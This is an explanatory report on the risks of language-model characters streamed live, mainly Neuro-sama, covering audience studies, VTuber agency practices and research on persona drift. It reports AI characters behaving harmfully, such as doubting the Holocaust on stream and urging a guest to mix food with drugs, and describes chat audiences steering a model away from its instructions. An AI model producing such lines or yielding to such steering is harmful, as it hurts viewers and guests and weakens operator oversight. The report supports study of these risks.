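# Risks of running language models as ongoing characters before live audiences

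## What a live AI character is, and how its audience has been studied

A live AI character is a named character who continues from one show to the next and whose words a language model generates in real time before an audience. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The character usually appears as an animated figure on a streaming site such as Twitch. Viewers type messages in a public chat, and the character answers some of them out loud within seconds. The operator is the person or company that runs the character and is responsible for it. The best-known example, Neuro-sama, has been running for almost four years, and many of its fans watch nearly every day.

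The format comes from VTubing. A VTuber is a streamer who appears as an animated avatar, nearly always with a human performer supplying the voice and movements. Fans call that performer the nakanohito, Japanese for "the person inside". *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 20,000 active VTubers in December 2022. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025) lists the performer's illness, mental strain and private scandals among the things that can damage or end a popular character. Replacing the performer with software seems to be a way to avoid these risks.

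People are still involved, though. Neuro-sama's creator, a pseudonymous British programmer called Vedal, appears in many streams as a small green turtle. Human streamers come on as guests, and human musicians write and produce the songs. Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, describe AI streamers as autonomous performers, while Wei, He and Tyson conclude that Neuro-sama is the centerpiece of a show that humans make. Both descriptions can be true, because people arrange nearly everything around the model's lines but the model composes the lines unaided, and the definition above depends only on the lines.

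### From a chat message to a spoken reply

Livestream viewers can pay to have a chat message highlighted. These paid messages are called SuperChats on YouTube, and on Twitch viewers pay for them with tokens called Bits. During one Neuro-sama stream, a viewer spent 500 Bits to ask what the character remembered about them. Neuro-sama had been talking about memory in general, and according to Ye and colleagues, the question prompted a new segment in which the character asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them. There are about five steps between the typed question and the spoken answer.

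Software has to choose which messages the character answers. In the streams that Ye and colleagues logged, Neuro-sama's chat received 550,628 messages over 20.6 hours, or more than seven a second. A character that answered one message every ten seconds would leave about seventy others unanswered each time. Highlighting makes paid messages stand out, but how Neuro-sama's software chooses among the rest is not public.

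The operator's software then sends the chosen message to the language model along with other text. This typically includes instructions describing the persona (the traits, manner, history and limits that make the character recognizable), the most recent part of the conversation, and notes from earlier shows. The notes are needed because a language model keeps nothing from one run to the next. If a character seems to recall last month's joke, either the software stored the joke and added it to the model's input, or the operator changed the model itself through further training. The operator can quickly delete a stored note, but a habit that came from training is much harder to remove.

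It is unclear which of the two Neuro-sama relies on, or in what mixture. Vedal told Vice in January 2023 that the character ran on a large language model (*This Virtual Twitch Streamer Is Controlled Entirely by AI*). Jessa Lingel, a communication researcher who has studied the streams, says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* that the character's exchanges with chat "become part of her learning dataset". That sounds like training, but the remark doesn't specify how much chat is included or who selects it. Vedal has declined on stream to explain the speech model. An early report, Tubefilter's *There’s an AI VTuber now and it has 70,000 followers on Twitch*, attributes this to fear of copycats. The reconstructions of the system that hobbyists have published are guesses.

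Before anyone hears the model's reply, software called an output filter checks it and can block parts of it. When Neuro-sama's filter blocks a line, the voice says "filtered" instead, so the audience knows something was blocked. In the character's first weeks, Vedal told Vice that some of the filters used AI and that a human still had to moderate. The arrangement may be quite different now.

A text-to-speech program turns the approved text into a voice, captions appear on screen, and animation software moves the avatar. These parts run side by side and do not always match. Commenters in Hu and Freeman's sample noticed that the avatar often blushed just before speaking, and one thought it was embarrassed by what it was about to say. Hu and Freeman interpreted the blush as a mistimed animation. Playing games takes another program. The fan-written Virtual YouTuber Wiki describes one model that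 plays from a grayscale picture of 80 by 60 pixels, a second that writes the replies and a third that voices them. Because "the AI" on screen is several systems, a strange moment on a stream may have started in any of them.

### Neuro-sama and N3on

Neuro-sama began in 2018 as a bot that played the rhythm game *osu!* and had no voice, face or personality. Vedal relaunched it on December 19, 2022 with a language model, a synthetic voice and a free sample avatar. Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks the next month, but its audience kept growing. In March 2023 Vedal added a second character, Evil Neuro, which started as a clone for Neuro-sama to talk to and became a twin sister with its own voice and temperament. Neuro-sama got an original avatar that May. In August 2024 the show expanded to the Chinese platform Bilibili, and it now streams in English and Chinese at the same time.

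As of late 2026, Neuro-sama has 1.01 million followers on Twitch, 1.13 million on Bilibili and 926,000 subscribers on YouTube. Wei and colleagues recorded 845,000 on Twitch and 753,000 on YouTube in September 2025, so those audiences have grown by about 20% and 23% in little over a year. Following is free, and one fan may follow on all three sites, so these totals overstate the number of people who watch. Live audiences are far smaller. Streams averaged about 5,700 viewers in June 2023, and a fundraising stream in January 2025 peaked above 45,000. However, a Twitch subscription usually costs money every month, and the channel ranks third in the site's history by subscriptions.

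The character is live only part of the time. Vedal first ran nine-hour sessions, then cut them to two or three hours, partly to keep the shows from becoming dull and partly to leave time for maintenance.

On September 7, 2026, the 22-year-old streamer N3on told his followers on X that he had done his "last stream as a human being" and was now the world's first AI streamer, according to Ocho (2026) in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*. He said the stream would never end and that it used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and technology from the company Higgsfield. Other X users attached a note pointing out that Neuro-sama had been streaming since 2022. Fans were angry, and N3on replied on a stream the same day, "First off, it's not AI." He added that he was still live every day himself and that the experiment gave people something to watch when he was not.

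Those statements contradict each other. If a language model was producing the words, this was a live AI character modeled on a living person, running without a break while that person slept. If not, N3on had advertised a character that did not exist. A viewer who had only his word could not tell which was true. His first post also included the request "don't make me do anything that can jail me." He seems to have assumed that the audience could steer the double and that he would be held responsible for what it did.

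### How a stream differs from a private chat

The live AI character is most similar to the companion chatbot, which a company builds to keep up a personal relationship with a user, usually in private. Replika is a well-known example. Hu and Freeman point out that most research on AI in social roles has looked at one person talking with one system. Some of that research applies to streaming, but having a live audience changes a good deal.

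A live character can't adjust to each listener the way a companion chatbot can, because it has thousands of listeners who want different things, and often a guest as well. One commenter in Hu and Freeman's data described a stream on which Evil Neuro kept urging a guest to mix chicken with a lot of drugs. The commenter believed the guest was already doing badly and found the scene very uncomfortable. The exchange was public, so any viewers who shared this worry saw it too.

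Live streams also leave less time to check answers. Private chatbots, like live characters, send out answers that no human has read, but a private service can hold a doubtful answer for a few seconds with little harm, and a bad one reaches a single user. On a stream, silence spoils the show, and a bad line reaches the whole audience before the operator can mute it.

The audience also rewards the lines that would most worry a careful operator. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 90% of fans rated the "unpredictable, surprising atmosphere" as important or very important in drawing them in, and more than 90% found Neuro-sama less predictable than human VTubers. Wei and colleagues found viewers celebrating when swearing slipped past the filter. A private user may also enjoy a rude surprise, but on a live stream a few thousand strangers cheer it on in the chat that supplies the character's next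 input.

Users of a companion chatbot typically pay for their own access, and one user's payment takes nothing from other users, whereas viewers of a stream compete for replies from a single character. In the hours that Ye and colleagues logged, Neuro-sama received 838 paid messages, about 41 an hour, compared with about 12 an hour for each of two human VTubers. The viewer who asked about memory got an answer and, for a while, changed what everyone else was watching.

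Finally, the show leaves recordings. Of the fans in the same survey, 96% had first come across Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations; 17% named friends and 7% forums. Eight of the twelve fans the team interviewed mainly watched clips rather than the live streams. A clip can also reach many more people than the rest of the stream. In December 2025 a stream broke a Twitch fundraising record, but The Express Tribune (2025) reported that attention moved to a short exchange in which the character asked Vedal, "Do you think I’ll ever be real?" People who see that line in a clip miss the jokes that came before it, and the operator cannot take it back.

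Most viewers are therefore watching a conversation that they have no part in most of the time. Media researchers use the term "parasocial interaction" for a viewer's sense, while watching, of being in contact with a performer who does not know them, and "parasocial relationship" for the lasting bond that the viewer feels between shows. The description "does not know them" fits a live AI character slightly less well, because its software may store a fact about a viewer and bring it up later. But with seven messages arriving every second, this will happen to few viewers.

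### The four audience studies

Nearly all the detailed evidence about such an audience comes from four studies of Neuro-sama. Three have come up already. The fourth, "I am Neuro, who are you?", is a December 2025 article by Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel on what makes the character seem authentic.

| Study | What the researchers collected | Where it came from | How they analyzed it |
|---|---|---|---|
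| Ye and colleagues | 334 survey responses, 12 interviews, chat and paid-message logs from 22 streams | Fan groups on Discord and the Chinese service QQ, social media, personal contacts; English-language Twitch streams | Percentages, coding by hand, language models for the logs |
| Hu and Freeman | 1,891 comments, January 2023 to April 2025 | One fan-run YouTube channel of stream clips | Coding by hand |
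| Wei and colleagues | 108,037 Reddit posts and comments and 136,083 YouTube comments, January 2023 to May 2025 | The main fan forum, five general VTuber forums, the official YouTube channel | A language model for sorting, automatic topic groups, then coding by hand |
| Wu and Lingel | 15 months of streams and the official fan Discord | The streams and the fan community itself | Observation without taking part, close reading |

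The article by Wu and Lingel is the least quantitative of the four. Its abstract, reproduced in lane's *Papers*, a software project's reading list, describes the method as "non-participant observation and textual analysis". This method suits a question about how a community gives meaning to what the character says, but it doesn't measure how often anything happens.

The people in these studies are mostly committed fans. Ye and colleagues recruited in fan groups and raffled three Neuro-sama plush toys among the respondents to attract people who cared. More than half of the respondents watched almost daily. The interviewees were ten men and two women between 18 and 28, most of them students. Hu and Freeman studied comments under a fan channel's clips and dropped every comment of ten words or fewer, which cut more than 30,000 comments to about 9,000 before sampling. People who write longer comments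 there are not casual viewers. About 92% of Wei and colleagues' Reddit material comes from the forum for Neuro-sama fans. These samples would therefore include few viewers who watched for a month, disliked how it affected them and left.

The percentages also measure different things from study to study. The survey reports shares of respondents, while Wei and colleagues usually report shares of the posts that bear on one question, and a single fan can write hundreds of posts. Hu and Freeman sampled videos with fewer comments more heavily, taking 20 comments from a video that had 625 and 2 from a video that had 5. This gave them the wider range of opinions they wanted, but it also means that their figure of 9.25% of comments raising emotional damage doesn't estimate how common that worry is among viewers, or even among commenters.

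Two of the teams used language models for much of the reading. Ye and colleagues compared theirs with a human coder on 100 chat messages per streamer and found good agreement, with scores between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For paid messages, one author checked 50 of the 1,398 and agreed with the model every time. Wei and colleagues report an average accuracy of 96.4% on hand-checked samples of 200 posts for each question, but that figure is less reassuring for rare categories. For instance, only about 2% of posts expressed the view that AI can soon replace human performers, so a program that answered "no" to every post would score about 98% on that label.

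The comparison with human VTubers needs care because much of what can be said about the difference an AI performer makes depends on it. It sets one AI channel, Neuro-sama's, beside two human ones, Filian's and Camila's. Ye and colleagues sensibly matched the channels by language, style and audience size, but three channels are too few to separate the effect of an AI performer from the habits of one particular audience. Camila has also recorded songs with Neuro-sama, so their audiences probably overlap. The team included only ordinary talk streams without special events, although its own survey found that fans pay mostly on special occasions (68%), so the logs leave out the streams where spending is likely to be heaviest.

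The measure of attachment also does not match the research question, which was about parasocial relationships. The survey used twelve statements adapted from a scale of parasocial interaction, such as feeling relaxed and comfortable while watching. Viewers can feel close to a character during a stream and forget it by the next day, so the statements do not reliably identify fans whose attachment lasts.

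None of the four studies measures harm over time. The two comment collections cover more than two years but do not follow particular people. The survey questioned each fan once, and Wu and Lingel observed a community rather than tracking individuals. No team recorded viewers' sleep, spending or mood before they found the character and again a year later. The studies do include fans' own reports of comfort and sadness. They also include comments from viewers who fear that someone will get hurt, which are good evidence that those viewers were worried but do not establish that anyone was harmed.

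## Assigning responsibility: what agencies for virtual performers do

A viewer who thinks that a live AI character has hurt someone can complain only to the people who run it. Hu and Freeman call this problem a lack of emotional accountability, meaning that the character affects people's feelings but can't answer for it, so the blame falls on a creator who often can't fully control it. One commenter in their sample wrote that Vedal "got actual death threats because of this", from someone upset by a computer program. Hu and Freeman give no other evidence of the threats. The comment does fit a wider pattern in the Reddit and YouTube data, where fans treat Vedal as the person who decides what the project does.

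VTuber agencies have years of experience taking responsibility for what their characters do. The largest, hololive production, belongs to the Japanese company COVER Corp. (Cover). Its rival Anycolor runs Nijisanji. Most of what outsiders know about their methods comes from the companies' own notices and Cover's published interviews with its staff. These sources describe how the companies intend to work, and the companies' admissions of failure are more informative than their self-praise.

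### How the agencies work

Agencies vet performers before they debut. hololive production accepts applicants aged 18 or older, puts them through several interviews and tests, and trains those it selects. Its application form asks for a five-minute self-introduction in character. The company then usually supplies the character. For HOLOSTARS, one of Cover's groups, a popular illustrator designs the avatar. Wei and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that company ownership leaves performers with little control over their own persona and can lead to disputes. When performers leave, they normally have to give up the character.

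Each hololive performer has a manager. COVER Corp.'s *Creating a Place Where Talents Shine the Brightest* reports 50 to 60 managers, with an average of two performers each. In the early days one manager had as many as nine. Managers help with streams, travel with performers to shoots, look after their mental health and negotiate between them and the sales department.

Other staff handle risky topics. Takashi Kato, Cover's head of administration, says in COVER Corp.'s *Achieving Creators' Dreams and Creating a Challenge-Oriented Organization* that staff check the content of livestreams and warn performers about it in advance. Cover also has a set procedure for crises, which starts with the departments involved and then moves to dealing with outsiders. A single topic can do serious harm. Wei and colleagues link Cover's exit from the Chinese market to a performer who mentioned Taiwan, and they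 quote a Neuro-sama fan who hopes the show never mentions it. The worry is reasonable, since Neuro-sama now streams in Chinese too.

During the streams, moderators watch the chat. According to COVER Corp.'s *The Guardians Behind the Scenes*, the company had about 11,000 streams to moderate in 2020 and more than 18,000 in 2022, or about fifty a day. Its Japanese moderators worked only from 10 a.m. to 2 a.m. until January 2023, when they began covering all hours. The team now has nearly 80 members for more than 70 performers. All are direct employees, so Cover can immediately correct a moderator who has been too strict or too lenient. Cover tells them to lean toward leaving comments up. A moderator who is unsure about a comment takes no immediate action and refers it to senior staff, who decide "as accountable employees".

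The agencies also set rules for fans. hololive production's *Supporter Guideline* asks them to encourage performers who fail at something and to respect fans who disagree. COVER Corp.'s firmer *Basic Policy on Customer Harassment* applies to paid comments as well as free ones. It counts both repeated demands made through gifts and unreasonable demands to cancel a collaboration as harassment. But COVER doesn't want fans to enforce its rules themselves. According to Automaton's *hololive discourages fans from “vigilante behavior” in guideline update*, the company asks people who spot a breach of its fan-art rules to report it and not to expose the offender on social media.

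Anycolor tries to keep some messages from reaching performers. Siliconera reported that, from June 2023, the company's rules for fan letters barred personal information and social media IDs. Siliconera's *Anycolor Puts Out PSA About Negative Comments* reports that the company also asks fans who see abuse online to submit a form rather than tell the performer.

Agencies refer serious cases to lawyers and the police. COVER Corp.'s *Announcement of Measures Taken to Combat Defamation and Other Infringements of Rights* reports 149 legal actions and 1,411 deleted posts between April 2025 and March 2026. Anycolor set up a task force in September 2020 that handled about 90 cases in its first year, including stalking and death threats. Task force members go with victims to the police station, and a company physician provides mental health care. The two companies' totals aren't comparable as measures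 of abuse, because Anycolor counts cases of every kind and Cover counts legal actions separately.

### What the person inside supplies

Very little of what agencies do involves supplying the performer's lines. Cover's managers say they avoid acting as producers who give instructions. The company can work this way because the nakanohito, the person who plays the character, does a great deal of checking without being asked.

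When a viewer's message sounds desperate, a human streamer will usually drop the joke, speak to the viewer directly and perhaps ask a moderator to follow up after the show. A language model may answer the message kindly, then return to teasing in its next reply. One of Hu and Freeman's commenters complained of this, writing that viewers can't "instantly go from sad to happy like AI."

Performers also turn down bad ideas. In Cover's interview about managers, the head of the department explains that the sales staff want a project to succeed, while the performer has to face the fans' reaction and so looks harder at what could go wrong. The manager then works out a compromise. A model has no reputation to protect and doesn't have to face the fans afterward, so it probably won't object to a sponsor's script that an operator pastes into its instructions, unless the script breaks a rule the model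 learned in training.

A human performer remembers past mistakes and has reasons not to repeat them. Agencies rely on this when they issue warnings. A live AI character will repeat its mistake unless somebody changes the software.

A performer can also apologize. A model can produce the words, and one commenter noticed that Evil Neuro "says sorry a lot", but the character loses nothing by apologizing and isn't bound to behave differently afterward. Hu and Freeman suggest that operators present ethical improvements as part of the story, for instance in streamed lessons where the character appears to learn from its mistakes. Many viewers would enjoy these lessons, but they would also encourage viewers to think that the character had taken responsibility, when a programmer had changed the software. If a real person has been hurt, the operator should apologize in their own name and say what has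 changed.

### Which practices carry over to a model

The practices that deal with the audience carry over most easily. Chat moderation, rules for fans and reports to the police work the same way whether a person or a language model is speaking on stream. Insults aimed at the character no longer hurt a performer, but they still matter because the model receives chat as input. Guests, moderators and the operator need as much protection as before, and Cover's harassment policy already includes employees, contractors and business partners.

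An operator of an AI character can take only some of the legal actions that an agency can take for human performers. An insult to Neuro-sama does not injure anyone's personal honor as an insult to a human performer does, so an operator would have to rely on other rights. Anycolor's task force used copyright to demand the removal of degrading pictures of its characters, and an operator who owns the artwork could do the same.

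Ownership is simpler in one respect when a language model plays the character, because there is no performer to dispute it. However, the operator may own the name, avatar and stored notes but rent the model that writes the lines. A supplier the audience never sees can then change how the character talks.

For a model, the nearest equivalent to an audition is a long private trial in which testers play a hostile chat, an unhappy viewer and a guest who wants to change the subject. A trial is weaker evidence about a model than an audition is about a person, because the operator can update the software the week after the model passes. Each significant change therefore requires a new round of tests.

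Moderation of the performer needs the largest change. Cover's software records whether streams follow internal guidelines, and staff review the results, but most of the moderators' work concerns what fans write. With a live AI character, somebody must also watch what the performer says. A doubtful chat comment can stay up briefly while a moderator considers it, but a doubtful line from the character is best held back because the operator can't withdraw it afterward.

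A model doesn't need rest, travel or counseling, so about half of a manager's job disappears. Someone still has to do the rest, which includes refusing sponsors and preparing guests, and this work is easy to forget when there is no performer to ask for it. Topic warnings become instructions and filters for the model. Cover trains new moderators by having them search a collection of past incidents to see how colleagues handled them. An AI operation could keep a similar log and replay the old cases to each new version of the model.

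An agency can warn, suspend or dismiss a performer, and the prospect of this affects how the performer behaves. An operator has no substitute for these sanctions when a language model runs the character. Switching the character off or retraining it may well fix a fault, but the threat of either does not deter the character.

### Where human-run agencies have failed

Despite these arrangements, Anycolor had a very public dispute with Selen Tatsuki, a popular Nijisanji performer. On December 25, 2023, she released a cover of the song "Last Cup of Coffee", and the agency made the video private three hours later, according to Tokyo Weekender's *Nijisanji responds after Selen Tatsuki comments*. Anycolor ended her contract on February 5, 2024, citing breaches of contract and misleading posts on social media (Anime News Network, 2024). Anime Corner's *Selen Tatsuki, Top Nijisanji Talent, Terminated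 by Agency* reports Anycolor's claim that it had warned her in May 2023, after posts that blamed her rule violations on the company's mismanagement. Anycolor also complained that she had asked fans to upload the private video themselves.

The agency also said that a music video had lacked proper authorization. But Siliconera reported that LilyPichu, whose song it was, said she had given permission in August 2022. Both statements could be true if the video needed some other approval. The public record doesn't settle who was right about the contract.

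The company's conduct afterward is easier to judge. It told investors that the financial effect would be "negligible" (quoted in Siliconera), which angered fans. On February 12 several of its English-language performers gave their view of the dispute on a stream, and the chief executive, Riku Tazumi, followed with a video statement. According to Dot Esports' *Selen Tatsuki situation worsens as NIJISANJI EN doubles down*, neither video repaired the damage, and in some cases they added to it. Siliconera reported that Anycolor then confirmed sharing some of the information from Selen and her lawyer with those performers. Tazumi apologized for the word "negligible" in a statement printed by ITmedia. The sponsor HYTE cancelled its Nijisanji products and refunded buyers, according to UnGeek's *HYTE cancels its collaboration with Nijisanji after Selen termination* (2024).

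An AI character could not have had this dispute, because it can't hire a lawyer or contradict its operator in public. That spares the operator some trouble, but it also removes a check on the operator. Fans learned how Anycolor treated its performers partly because one of them objected. With an AI character, the only inside account of its management comes from the people who manage it.

VShojo, another agency, shut down in 2025 after it struggled financially and many of its performers left, and its chief executive took full responsibility (Anime Corner, *Hololive Operators File Multiple Lawsuits Over Defamation and Copyright Infringement*). Human performers can leave a failing company and start again elsewhere, but a character cannot do this if the operator owns its model, notes and passwords.

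Cover has had less dramatic failures. Kato, its head of talent management, admits that news about performers' health and unexpected events was sometimes passed on so late that critics called the company "too slow". This happened because important information stayed between one performer and one manager. Cover has since added coordinators and a shared database, and in 2025 its president and other managers began regular interviews with performers. Kato also acknowledges that Cover received official recommendations under Japan's Subcontractor Act, which protects smaller suppliers. Cover came to depend too heavily on individuals even with more than 50 managers, and a project built around one programmer is at greater risk of this.

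### Whether an AI character avoids scandal

Supporters of AI performers often point out that a character without a human performer has no private life to expose. The case of Uruha Rushia, a hololive character, shows why agencies might find this attractive. She often joked about being jealous when viewers mentioned other streamers, and her birthday merchandise in 2022 included a "lifelong engagement ring". Anime News Network's *Cover Corp Addresses Harassment of hololive Virtual YouTuber Uruha Rushia* (2022) put her earnings for that January at 17 million yen, or almost $150,000. By February she was being harassed. Wei and colleagues attribute the end of her contract mainly to revelations about the performer's romantic life, although they cite only one web article for this.

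Fans also forgive a model more readily. In Wei and colleagues' data, viewers mostly found Neuro-sama's insults amusing, and one post dismissed anyone who took offense as "a fool getting triggered by AI." The researchers attribute this to viewers not taking the words as any person's opinion. Fans of human VTubers also tolerate rudeness, but earlier research found that they don't accept it on subjects such as racism.

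Still, a platform may be less forgiving than the fans. Twitch suspended Neuro-sama in January 2023 for "hateful conduct" after the character expressed doubt about the Holocaust on stream. If a human performer had said the same thing, an agency would have had a chance to notice such views beforehand in an interview, but in this case nobody held the view.

The operator's private life matters as well. Wei and colleagues found 2,921 Reddit posts and 6,483 YouTube comments about concerns over Vedal's role. About 32% of the posts and 41% of the comments dealt with him as the main decision-maker, and others discussed his stability or his friendships with the streamers who appear as guests. One fan wrote, "I honestly wouldn’t watch anymore if Neuro is taken over by someone else." Wei and colleagues conclude that the risks once attached to the nakanohito, the performer behind the avatar, have moved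 to the developer. A professional team might spread those risks across several people, but the researchers warn that it could also spoil the father-and-daughter comedy and make other streamers less willing to collaborate.

The claim is therefore true of the character but not of the project. An operator who believes it may make the serious mistake of deciding that the show needs no crisis plan.

### A division of duties for a small operation

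A small team can't copy Cover's departments, but it can decide before the first show who does what. The division of work below, which nobody has tested, adapts the agencies' practices to the gaps described above.

| Duty | Who should hold it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the persona | The operator, publicly named under a real or stage name | Approving changes to instructions and stored notes; accepting or refusing sponsors; apologizing |
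| Watching the output | A person who stays off screen for the whole show | Listening to every line, muting the character, logging mistakes |
| Stopping the show | The output watcher or the operator, each acting alone | Ending the stream without asking permission |
| Looking after guests | A person the guest already knows | Agreeing on limits beforehand, checking on the guest during and after the show |
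| Looking after viewers | A lead chat moderator | Removing abuse, following up on worrying messages, passing threats to the operator's deputy |

One person can hold several of these duties, but whoever watches the output should not also be performing. Vedal often does both, and a commenter in Hu and Freeman's sample said he "sometimes gets way too busy managing Neuro." A co-host also has a reason not to cut off a shocking line, since the audience may love it. For the same reason, the watcher needs authority to stop the show even when the operator wants to continue.

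This arrangement limits how long the character can be live. Keeping one watcher on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before covering holidays or illness. An operator who can't pay for that should run shorter shows, as Vedal does.

Volunteers can do much of the chat moderation. For *Coordination and Collaboration*, Cai and Wohn (2022) interviewed 40 volunteer moderators on Twitch and found that they worked as effective teams, partly because they talked informally and developed their standards together. However, volunteers are often fans and may hesitate to interrupt a favorite character. Cover's rule that accountable employees settle the doubtful cases is worth keeping, even if the operator is the only such person.

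Guests need particular care because they face the character in public. A fan quoted by Wei and colleagues liked that Vedal usually befriends a collaborator before introducing them to Neuro-sama, which gives him a fair chance of knowing what would upset them. Cover's database of performers even lists foods they dislike. A list of subjects that are painful for a guest would also be useful, but it belongs with the output watcher, because the character may read it out if the operator puts it in the model's instructions.

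Finally, the operator needs a deputy who has the passwords, knows how to shut the system down and can tell the audience what has happened if the operator falls ill. The deputy should also read threats sent to the operator and report them to the police, so that the operator doesn't have to deal with them alone.

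## Keeping the character consistent over months

Persona drift is the movement of a model's behavior away from its intended persona, within one conversation or over months. It has four likely causes: the persona instructions lose influence as a conversation grows, stored notes make accidental behavior recur, the audience rewards extreme lines, and a different model replaces the original. An agency can ask a human performer why a character has changed, but the operator of a live AI character has to find the cause without that help.

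Fans seem to want a character that is both surprising and steady. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, more than 90% found Neuro-sama less predictable than human VTubers, yet 83% said its actions reflect a coherent and distinctive personality. Both answers can be true if the first is about single lines and the second is about traits. A regular viewer can predict that Neuro-sama will pester Vedal, but not how. One commenter quoted by Hu and Freeman praised its attempts to steal Vedal's arms as "such a consistent through line", though few people would have predicted that goal. The operator's task is to keep the character's traits and limits steady while its lines vary.

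In laboratory studies, language models often leave an assigned role within a few dozen messages. Some fans nevertheless think that the technology keeps a character consistent automatically. One interviewee told Ye and colleagues that Neuro-sama "never breaks character" because it has no nakanohito (human performer), and the researchers conclude that fans treat consistency as a kind of authenticity. Fans may miss changes in a character or welcome them, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it has stayed as the operator intended. Another interviewee said that upgrades to intelligence, personality and voice made the character's growth "very evident".

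### How the instructions lose influence

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and for each piece it gives some parts of its input more weight than others, which researchers call attention. The persona instructions, which usually come first, make up most of the input when a show begins, but an hour later they may be a small part of a long transcript.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the model LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as always replying in French. For each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 of these conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its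 partner's.

The team also measured the share of attention that a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to its instructions. That share stayed almost level while the model was writing and dropped sharply between turns, after the other speaker's text had arrived. Attention and compliance fell together, which suggests but doesn't prove that one causes the other. If outside text does weaken the effect of the instructions, a persona is hard to maintain in a live chat, because strangers add new text every few seconds.

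Newer models still drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Each model played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations where the researchers did nothing to stop drift, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the student's 14th and last reply.

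The model often slides back toward the polite, helpful assistant its makers trained it to be. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models playing depressed patients tend to be "cured" within a few turns. But a model can also drift away from the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were near one end of this "Assistant Axis", and ghosts, tricksters and bards were near the other.

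Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing a user's emotional troubles or whether the AI was conscious. When the researchers deliberately pushed the models far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write in mystical, poetic prose.

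One of these risky subjects, the character's own thinking and existence, is popular with Neuro-sama's audience. It was among the most common themes, at 19%, when fans in the survey described what had made them regular viewers. A playful character probably starts out unlike the default assistant, so it could drift back into blandness or further away into solemn speeches about its soul.

The length of a conversation may matter less than its content. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models parts of a long recorded coding session, then asked them questions such as what their favorite programming language was. In 17 of the models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In an extension to 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and did not grow afterward. Lu and colleagues also found that recent content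 mattered, with the latest user message alone explaining 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Restarting the conversation every hour may therefore achieve little, because a few minutes of the wrong chat messages could be enough to move the character.

### How memory preserves accidents

The notes that carry a character from one show to the next can turn a mistake into a lasting trait. For example, the model might misread a message and say, in character, that it is afraid of ducks. Viewers send duck jokes, and the software mentions the fear in its summary of the show. At the next show, the model receives this summary, treats the fear as part of the persona and brings it up again, so the next summary is likely to include it too. After a month, the notes may contain more material about ducks than about anything the operator wrote.

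Nobody seems to have measured how often models repeat mistakes from their notes about a character, but two findings make it plausible. Abdulhai and colleagues scored each line of a dialogue on whether it fitted the persona description and whether it fitted the character's own earlier lines. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct almost never contradicted its earlier lines (scoring 0.99 out of 1), but it strayed from the description in nearly four lines out of ten (scoring 0.62). A model like this would probably repeat whatever was in its notes about the character, including the mistakes.

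In long coding sessions, software saves space by replacing older text with a summary. Ding and colleagues examined 169 of these replacements and found that they did not return the model to its normal manner, as drift changed by an average of only 0.03 points. The sessions lasted hours rather than months, and the researchers did not test notes about a character.

### The audience feedback loop

The audience can change a character through a short feedback loop and a long one. The short one takes seconds. The character says something shocking, the chat fills with laughter and requests for more, and the software passes some of those messages to the model as its next input. Li and colleagues found that a model picks up its partner's instructions, which suggests how this could work. Neuro-sama's viewers try to steer it unusually often. Questions and commands were the largest category in its chat,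 at 26% of messages, whereas general reactions were more common in the chats of the two human VTubers.

The longer feedback loop takes weeks and involves the operator. If the operator trains the model on popular exchanges, or rewrites its instructions to get more of what viewers clip and share, the next version of the character will be closer to the last one's most extreme moments, and the audience will then need something stronger to be surprised.

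Many viewers believe that this has happened to Neuro-sama. One commenter in Hu and Freeman's sample wrote that the character has "been trained by both chat and Vedal to be mean", and another that constant praise has been "egging her to be more and more ruthless." Hu and Freeman also describe a closed loop in which the audience shapes the character's output and then rewards it. All of this is inference, because the researchers studied comments rather than the software, and Vedal has not published how the model's training data are chosen. Lingel's remark about a "learning dataset" is consistent with this but too vague to confirm it.

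The character may also seem to have grown crueler for other reasons. Vedal may have made it ruder on purpose, or a more capable model may be better at insults. Fans also share the most outrageous clips, so people who mainly watch clips would see a harsh character even if its average line had not changed in three years.

Laboratory studies don't settle the question, because the model had only one conversation partner in all the experiments described so far. The closest research on groups uses several AI agents. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions to debate made the agents' personas less stable. A Twitch chat is a different kind of group, since thousands of people share the same jokes and mostly cheer. An operator could test the short loop directly by replaying a recorded show to a copy of the character,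 once with the real chat and once with neutral messages.

### When the model changes

An operator adjusts a character's instructions until one model plays the part well, but another model may respond differently to the same instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three small models the same kinds of role and scored how well their lines fitted the description. As a student, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.82 and Gemma 2 2B scored 0.51. In open-ended conversation, Llama scored 0.62 and Gemma 0.87. A model's reputation for staying in character is therefore a poor guide to how well it will play a specific part.

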